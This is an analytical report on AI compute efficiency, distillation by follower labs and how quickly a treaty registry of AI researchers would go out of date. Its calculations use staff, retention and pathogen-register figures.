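On the same day, 4 December, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out in 2025. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" could leave out the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable.

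McCandlish also said that Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors, although it could not see their data. A company has an interest in saying this, but he used the figure to argue for regulating models trained with as few as 10²⁵ operations, which he said might affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

An outside estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) also supports rapid algorithmic progress, putting the gain in compute efficiency at about sixfold a year. The paper combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, whereas the 7.5-fold estimate comes from a single test. Three years of sixfold gains would be equivalent to having 216 times as much compute. By comparison, a Claude model trained in 2026 with just under 10²⁶ operations used only about five times as many as GPT-4 had three years earlier.

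These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Capability on such scales rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by efficiency. The share due to compute therefore depends on how fast compute happened to grow. In the frontier comparison by Mertens and colleagues, compute rose 5,000-fold and shared efficiency 7.5-fold:

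$$\frac{\log 5000}{\log 5000 + \log 7.5} \approx 81\%$$

Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency grows sixfold in the same year, the share due to compute is only 44%:

$$\frac{\log 4.1}{\log 4.1 + \log 6} \approx 44\%$$

Better methods would then account for most of the progress, although compute was still growing quickly.

Neither side's figure directly measures the gap between labs, either. Kaplan and Ho were describing growth over time. If every lab adopted each new method on the same day, methods could produce most of the growth while compute alone determined which lab was ahead.

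Progress has also changed since the regression's data end. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied figures OpenAI published on how well 13 models predicted unseen text from the company's own code before any reinforcement learning. Prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and much more compute almost at once. If so, even the full set of released scores would not show how much research and compute each contributed.

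### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A follower with less computing power may gain less from a method than the lab that invented it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, measures a method's gain with a function $f(C)$. If the old method needs $C$ operations to reach some result, the new one needs $C/f(C)$. For an ordinary improvement, $f$ is the same at every scale, but for some methods it grows with $C$.

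The transformer was one of these methods. In the experiments, it needed about an eighth as much compute as an older design, the LSTM, to reach an easy target and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for 2023, and estimated a 352-fold saving. The Chinchilla scaling laws gave a further 3.7-fold saving at that scale. All the improvements that worked equally well at every scale gave only a 2.6-fold saving combined.

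The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating a trend far beyond the data. A small error in the trend's slope would change the figure a lot. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

Separate experiments fit the idea that small developers gain less. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, that is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is less than sixfold a year partly because the experiments left out secret methods and reinforcement learning, and perhaps partly because the models were small.

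*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model of what this would mean. The usual assumption is that capability $C$ equals the quality of the algorithms $A$ times training compute $T$. In the extreme version, a developer benefits from better algorithms only up to the level its compute can support:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose a leading lab has $A = 100$ and $T = 100$, and a follower copies all its algorithms but has $T = 10$. Under the usual assumption, the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute. Under the extreme assumption, the leader's effective compute is 10,000 and the follower's is 100, a hundredfold gap even though both use the same algorithms.

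The relationship is probably somewhere in between. The same work suggests that developers may have found so many large-scale methods because they were expanding their compute and needed methods that worked at larger scale. Labs with few chips have reason to look for different methods. For example, DeepSeek's latent attention saves memory, which matters most to a developer short of hardware.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

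Followers can also gain capability by copying a leading model's outputs. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and usually discards the bad answers. It then trains its own model, the "student", on the remaining answers. The original method, which Google researchers developed in 2015, trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to all the possible outputs. Someone buying access to a commercial model often gets only the text, but that can be enough to train a student.

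Distillation worked better than reinforcement learning in one of DeepSeek's comparisons. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on answers from R1 instead. Epoch AI estimated that the distillation took about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3.

A model's size limits how much it can learn from another model's answers. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME after training on R1's answers, while R1 scored 79.8%. On graduate-level science questions, the small model scored 33.8% and R1 scored 71.5%.

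In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distilling Claude. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, summarised the allegation as involving more than 16 million interactions through over 24,000 accounts. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation by Chinese companies. All three American companies said the distillation broke their terms of service.

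Anthropic attributed at least 10 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. If each contained 10,000 tokens, they would have yielded about 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as the R1 answers used to train the Qwen models. The exchange count depends on Anthropic's judgment of what was distillation, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Even if the count is right, it does not measure how much the data improved the resulting models.

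Epoch AI tentatively estimated that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, could reduce the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The savings can look much larger on a single mathematics test, but a distilled model may do well on that test and badly elsewhere. A follower still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. It can also only distill models it has access to, which ruled out Mythos Preview for most followers.

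Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the Senate that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but she thought it was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, mostly by supplying data, but it cannot reproduce a whole model. Toner said that Chinese researchers were "genuinely innovative" and that followers could also get secrets from hackers and departing staff. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company developed its technology.

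### Whether copying methods can close a tenfold gap in compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that followers probably could not overcome such a gap by copying methods. A copied method helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and leading labs can copy followers too, especially those that publish. The follower also has to train a new model with the method, and the leading labs keep improving theirs in the meantime. Copying does not remove the need for experiments either, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spent much more on those than on final training runs.

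R1 seems to be an exception. Epoch AI estimated that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that o1 took ten times as many, yet R1 came close to o1 within about four months. But the o1 figure is a guess, and Epoch AI treated reasoning models as an unusually large breakthrough, which may not happen often.

The measured lag offers another test. Suppose a follower has every method the leaders have but only a tenth of their compute, and both sides' compute grows at the same rate. Efficiency grows each year by a factor $a$ and compute by a factor $c$. The follower reaches the leaders' present level once its effective compute has grown tenfold:

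$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(a \times c)}$$

The table uses the sixfold estimate of yearly efficiency growth and Aschenbrenner's lower figure of threefold. It also includes a case where training compute has stopped growing, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The last column shows how much extra efficiency the follower would need to trail by only seven months.

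| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in compute | Expected lag with equal know-how | Extra efficiency needed for a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 4.1-fold | 9 months | 1.5-fold |
| 3-fold | 4.1-fold | 11 months | 2.3-fold |
| 6-fold | None | 15 months | 3.5-fold |
| 3-fold | None | 25 months | 5.3-fold |

In every row, the expected lag is longer than the six to eight months by which followers actually trailed, so a tenfold shortage of compute could explain the entire gap without any shortage of know-how. To trail by so little, the best followers would need 1.5 to 5.3 times the efficiency that equal know-how would give them. That fits Epoch AI's view that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold.

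The calculation is rough. The tenfold figure describes the total spending of two companies, and the gap in training compute between DeepSeek or Moonshot and the leading labs may be smaller. Followers may also lack some know-how and make up for it with distillation, which would produce the same lag. If many methods help only at large scale, a follower with equal know-how would be further behind than the table shows.

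Still, the result supports Epoch AI's argument that copying methods is not enough to catch up. It also suggests that a follower with a tenth of the compute would trail by roughly nine months to two years, and that this gap would not necessarily keep growing.

How much such a gap matters depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. By the same formula, ten times as much compute cuts errors by about 30%. If the follower's model fails 10% of the time on a single step, the leader's would fail about 7% of the time, a difference that is easy to miss on a test. On a task with 20 such steps, the follower's model would succeed about 12% of the time and the leader's about 23%.

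Meta already had plenty of compute before its 2025 hiring campaign, and its gap then was probably mostly a lack of know-how, although new equipment also helped it catch up. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai seem to be short of compute instead, and more chips would probably help them more than another lab's secrets would.

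## How quickly a registry of researchers would go out of date

Copying methods does little for a developer without enough chips, so a list of skilled people could only be one part of a limit on frontier training. The most detailed proposal for tracking AI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also restricts computing. It contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone building superintelligence until it was safe. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

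Better methods would gradually weaken those limits. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the draft restricts research as well as chips. Article VIII covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

Article IX covers how to check that researchers comply. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. An international body could place auditors in high-risk organizations, interview people who used to work on restricted topics and monitor where they work now. Monitoring their employment would in practice require a personnel registry.

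As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs and in contact with scientists abroad. The centre helped the researchers find work, which gave them a reason to stay in touch. It is a weaker precedent for keeping the registry itself up to date. American weapons designers told MacKenzie that a newcomer needed perhaps ten years of training, so a list of weapons experts would gain few new names each year.

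Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also proposed tracking the location and employer of key researchers to check that they had not joined a secret project. They rated the idea "high" for technological readiness, meaning that no technical obstacle stands in the way, and rated chips that securely report their own location "low". But the ratings cover only technology, and a government could build a working database with information a year out of date.

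In 2026 Scher catalogued 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions. None is a separate employment register, but several would serve part of the same purpose. High-risk researchers would have to declare themselves to the authorities, who could then interview them. Intelligence agencies could search financial records for signs of secret hiring, and police could run sting operations that offer researchers illegal work. Scher ranked whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. He took as his example an American scheme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

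### How many people would be on the list

Estimates of the number of people with relevant skills run from under 150 to tens of millions, because they count different things.

In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Heath (2025) asked David Luan, the Adept co-founder who by then ran Amazon's AGI research lab, how many people really knew what they were doing. Luan said he would trust probably fewer than 150 people to train a frontier model with a giant amount of compute. He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of those 150, and he put the total at probably under 1,000. This was one person's guess in a podcast interview, but Scher and colleagues used it as evidence that a group of people numbering in the hundreds is critical to frontier AI.

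They estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the people credited on six models: 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen 3 and 168 for Kimi K2. They then nearly doubled the total of 2,708 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish contributor lists.

Credits are a rough guide to who has the know-how. According to Language Log's *AI Hyperauthorship*, Meta's list for Llama 3 had 222 core contributors, who had worked on it for at least two-thirds of the project, and 311 others, who had worked on it for at least a fifth. If the other five lists had the same proportions, about 1,100 of the 2,708 people would be core contributors. By contrast, Zeki's count of 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies is about four times the estimate of 5,000, though many of those staff do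 not work on language models.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust to lead a frontier run | Under 150 | Luan's guess |
| The same group plus other very valuable contributors | Under 1,000 | Luan's guess |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Credits on six models, nearly doubled |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No source given |
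| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Ten companies' total staff, 896,000 |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Course enrolments and users of developer websites |

The bottom rows are far too broad for a registry. The hardware figure includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones, and the last row draws on figures such as the 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course. Scher later settled on tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the researchers who matter to frontier development. A first list would probably need between 5,000 and 20,000 names, because Luan's 150 would leave out nearly everyone who does the daily work, and conference attendance is weak evidence of experience with large training runs.

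### How much of a lab's staff a year-old list would cover

A registry goes out of date as the people on it change jobs and others learn the same skills. It also loses value when knowledge that only the listed people had becomes public. Staff figures give a rough idea of the effect of job changes and newcomers.

Snapshot coverage is the share of the people who have the know-how today who were on a list made at an earlier date. For a single lab, a simple stand-in is the share of today's research staff who already worked there when officials made the list. Let $g$ be the yearly growth in staff and $r$ the number of people who join for each one who leaves. Growth equals arrivals minus departures, so if a share $d$ of the starting staff leaves, then $rd - d = g$ and

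$$d = \frac{g}{r-1}$$

After a year, a share $1-d$ of the original staff remains in a workforce that has grown to $1+g$ times its old size:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1-d}{1+g}$$

According to Zeki's figures, for example, Anthropic grows by 152% a year, and 22 people join for each one who leaves. For every 100 people on the list, about seven leave the lab during the year and 159 join it. The lab ends the year with 252 people, of whom 93 were on the list, so coverage is 37%. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the same rates continue for a second year and that new recruits leave as often as everyone else.

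| Lab | Leave, per 100 listed | Join, per 100 listed | Staff after a year | Coverage after one year | Coverage after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 159 | 252 | 37% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 21 | 118 | 197 | 40% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 27 | 54 | 127 | 57% | 33% |

Newcomers account for most of the drop in coverage at the two faster-growing labs. Even if nobody had left Anthropic, coverage there would have dropped to 40%. At DeepMind, departures matter about as much as growth, because coverage would have been 79% without departures.

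These percentages mix figures from different periods. The growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios of arrivals to departures come from 2025 for Anthropic and OpenAI and from the third quarter of 2026 for DeepMind. As a check, SignalFire's retention figures imply that DeepMind lost about 12% of its recruits a year, less than half the 27% in the table. At that rate, a year-old list would cover 70% of its staff. Using SignalFire's figures for the other two labs barely changes their coverage, which would be 35% for Anthropic and 42% for OpenAI.

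A joint list of several labs' staff would last longer, because some of each lab's recruits would already be listed as staff of another. If a third of Anthropic's recruits were already listed, coverage there would be 58% instead of 37%. Nolan reports Zeki's finding that research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022. If total staff grew at that rate and nobody left the sector, a list of everyone working in it at the start would cover 81% of staff after one year and 54% after three. Real coverage would be lower, since some people leave and others replace them.

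The calculation also counts recruits as fully skilled from their first day. Suppose recruits need a year of practice before they can help another organization train a frontier model. A list of everyone on the staff today, including beginners, would then contain nearly all of the lab's skilled people a year from now, whereas a list of only proven experts would start to miss people immediately as beginners became skilled. Officials would therefore do better to register recruits when they join than after they have proved themselves.

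### How long a listed employer stays correct

A person who changes jobs keeps the know-how, so a registry still has the right name but sends inspectors to the wrong company. Retention figures show how soon this happens. If people leave at a steady rate and a share $R$ remains after two years, half will have left after

$$h = \frac{2 \ln 2}{-\ln R} \text{ years}$$

| Company | Still there after two years | Half-life of a job entry |
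|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 6.2 years |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 5.6 years |
| OpenAI | 67% | 3.5 years |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 3.1 years |

By this measure, a registry would go out of date slowly. Even for people at Meta, a year-old list would give the wrong employer only about a fifth of the time. But SignalFire's figures predate the hiring contests of 2025, and people may become more or less likely to leave the longer they stay.

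Well-known researchers can move much faster. The first Llama paper had 14 authors, and 11 of them left Meta within 27 months, a half-life of about one year. For the AlphaFold 2 authors at DeepMind, the half-life was nearly six years. A registry would probably need correcting most often for the people competitors most want to hire, although newspapers often report their moves within days.

The two calculations give very different answers because one measures how long entries stay correct and the other measures how quickly the list becomes incomplete. At Anthropic, a typical person's recorded employer would stay correct for about six years, but within one year the list would be missing most of the people who worked there.

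### When other people learn what the listed people know

A registry can go out of date even if nobody on it moves and no lab hires anyone. Suppose that in August 2025 an official had listed the 470 people OpenAI credited on GPT-5 as the people able to build a model that good. About eight months later, DeepSeek had a model that CAISI estimated was roughly as capable. The official would have had to add DeepSeek's engineers, who had never worked on GPT-5.

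That delay is at the long end of the six- to eight-month lag for open-weight models. Published methods spread more widely but a little more slowly, reaching another developer's large model after seven to 16 months. Scher and colleagues expected similar delays under a halt that only some countries joined. They estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

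How much it matters that a registry goes out of date depends on what the registry is for. Leading labs keep finding new methods, so a list of their staff would continue to show who knew the newest ones. But a registry meant to enforce a fixed treaty limit would have to keep growing, because more people become able to exceed the limit as the skill spreads. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is already low for frontier models. DeepSeek used about three times that many for V3, and Thinking Machines used about 11 times that many for Inkling. The registry would therefore need to cover many follower labs from the start.

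Officials who keep a registry's addresses current still can't make people forget a published method. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) sorted the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily each could be reversed. He judged continued progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, and a failure of research restrictions difficult to reverse.

### If frontier training stopped

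The low coverage figures come from a period when labs were growing very fast. A treaty that banned frontier training would end most of their hiring, so the list would go out of date at a different rate.

Scher guessed that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He called the figure speculative and said it depended on whether people believed the ban would be enforced. If the supply of newly skilled people fell in the same proportion, a workforce that used to double each year would gain only one to ten people a year for every 100 already in it.

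| New people per year, per 100 | Coverage after one year | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| 10 | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| 100 (no ban) | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

A list made on the day the ban began could therefore remain useful for five or ten years. Its information about employers would go out of date much sooner, because labs would close teams and thousands of people would look for other work at once. The Soviet precedent is most relevant to this problem. A government that offered these people jobs or grants would know where they were, and they would have less reason to accept an offer from a country outside the treaty.

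Their skills would also fade, because nobody could legally practise on a frontier run. Ten years into a ban, many people on the registry would need a good deal of relearning before they could lead one. But some newcomers would be learning in the meantime. The draft treaty requires no approval for training runs below 10²² operations, about 250 times what Karpathy's chatbot needs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach that level in about a week. People could also still read everything that developers published before the ban.

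If the three labs kept growing at the rates used above, a list compiled two years before a ban took effect would cover only 14 to 33% of their research staff on the day the ban began. A list compiled that day from the labs' own records could cover nearly all of them. A government could prepare to compile such a list without keeping a permanent registry, by giving an agency the legal power to collect employment records quickly and requiring labs to keep them in a usable form. But people who expected a ban might move abroad before it began.

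### Updating the list from payrolls

A government could keep the list up to date by requiring labs to report every arrival and departure. At the rates in the first table, a list updated monthly would always cover at least about 92% of the staff at each of the three labs, and one updated quarterly would always cover at least 78%.

Payrolls would solve most of the problem inside the labs that report, but they would miss people who don't work for one. Founders work for months before a startup has a payroll, and EleutherAI relied on volunteers. Payrolls also don't show who has the know-how. Someone would have to decide whether a software engineer who keeps 10,000 chips running belongs on the list, and notice when people change roles within a lab, as DeepMind's AlphaFold researchers did.

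The larger gap is international, because an American payroll rule would not reach Chinese labs such as DeepSeek. Under the draft treaty, China would keep its own records and both countries would take part in the interviews, so each could check the other's list to some extent. But Barnett pointed out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a government unwilling to open its military data centres to inspectors might refuse to open classified research programmes too. Other countries would need a way to confirm that no such programme existed.

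A live record of where thousands of people work could also do harm. Scher and colleagues accepted that an authoritarian government could misuse it to track researchers. They argued that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and suggested limiting the agency's authority, sharing control of it internationally and being open about how it operates. Their draft also lets a researcher's home country supervise interviews to prevent misconduct. These safeguards would be weakest for researchers threatened by their own government, who would need them most.

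### An existing register of scientists

The United States already keeps a current list of people who do dangerous research. Laboratories that work with certain pathogens and toxins, such as those that cause anthrax and smallpox, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, and the FBI checks the records of everyone who applies for access. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 registered organizations had approval, which is similar to the number who would be in a registry of staff at the top AI companies.

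This register had 8,599 active individual approvals in 2023, which means it grew by only 3.5% in a year. Turnover is harder to work out because the 4,210 approvals the programme granted in 2024 combine new people, renewals, and people approved at more than one organization.

The figures still set limits on how fast the list ages. Of the people who held approval at the end of 2024, at least 303 were new, since that was the net increase. At most 4,210 were new, if the programme granted no renewals. A list from a year earlier would therefore have covered between 53% and 97% of them, and probably well above the middle of that range. If a third of the register came up for renewal each year, for example, renewals would account for about 2,900 approvals and coverage would be at least 85%.

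The register stays current because it works as a licence. Scientists have to apply if they want to handle anthrax legally, so officials do not have to search for newly qualified people. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its registration. Few people fail the check. In 2024 the programme barred 18 people, most often because they were in the country unlawfully.

An AI licence could work similarly if it controlled access to large clusters of chips. Anyone starting a big training run would need to be on the list, and the cluster's operators would check. A registry of know-how alone has no such point of control, because people can learn to train models without asking permission. The pathogen register also has a limitation that would matter more for AI. It records who may handle the material, not who knows how to, so a scientist who gives up access keeps the knowledge.

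### A short list of people who can lead a run

Another reply is that a registry needs to list only the few people without whom a frontier run would fail. Interviewing 150 people twice a year would take 300 interviews a year, compared with 10,000 for a list of 5,000. Barnett thought the small number of top researchers was an advantage for enforcement, because a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

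Luan expected the wider field to grow but the number of people with a real say in the best-funded projects to stay somewhat limited. He reasoned that people can work on separate features in ordinary software, but every decision in training a frontier model affects the others because the whole team produces a single model. Adding people can therefore make a project worse.

But a group's members can change while its size stays the same. In Heath's interview, Luan also said that newcomers do not need many years to reach the frontier, and that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. A list of leaders made in 2021 would not have included them.

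A short list also assumes that no project could succeed without someone on it. That may be true at the frontier, where mistakes are most expensive, but it is much less plausible for a project meant only to exceed a fixed limit with methods that are already public. Meta's core team for OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, had 11 people, and a secret project could probably find 11 capable engineers among the 500 whom Luan placed just below the top group. The short list is best used to decide whom to interview most often, because even on the first day it would leave out some people who could break a treaty.

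### Using the list together with chip controls

The draft treaty relies on chip controls, not researchers' names, to prevent a large training run. A list of chips would also go out of date, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years and companies buy more. But new chips are easier to count than new experts. Almost all the most advanced processors come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and inspectors could record them as they leave the factory, while new experts come from many labs and universities in many countries.

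Chip controls have the opposite weakness, because they become less effective as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, the rate Scher and colleagues used, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would in four years produce a model that would take 81 times as much compute to train today. That is about four times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. If a ban cut research effort to a tenth, and progress slowed in proportion, the gain over four years would be only about 1.6-fold. Research restrictions could therefore keep a chip limit effective for much longer, and a registry would help to the extent that it made people obey those restrictions.

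A registry could also help officials find hidden chips. If several experts left their jobs at the same time and nobody could say where they had gone, that would be a reason to look for a secret data centre. An incomplete list may be good enough for this purpose. If a secret project picks $k$ people at random from everyone with the know-how, and the list covers a share $c$ of them, the chance that at least one of the recruits is on it is

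$$1 - (1-c)^k$$

If a list covers 37% of researchers, the chance that it includes at least one member of a team of 11 is over 99%. With a two-year-old list that covers only 14%, the chance is still about 80%.

Those figures are too optimistic, because a careful government would not recruit at random. It could avoid anyone who had worked at a well-known lab, and a list with 37% coverage would leave it most of the field to choose from. Inspectors would also have to distinguish a listed person's disappearance from ordinary job changes. If 11% to 20% of 5,000 people changed jobs each year, inspectors would have 550 to 1,000 moves to check. With an old list, they could therefore catch a careless project but would probably miss one run by a competent intelligence service.

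Scher considered secret data centres the hardest problem, partly because AI systems may eventually do most of the research. A covert project would then need only compute and a copy of a capable model, and would not have to recruit experts.
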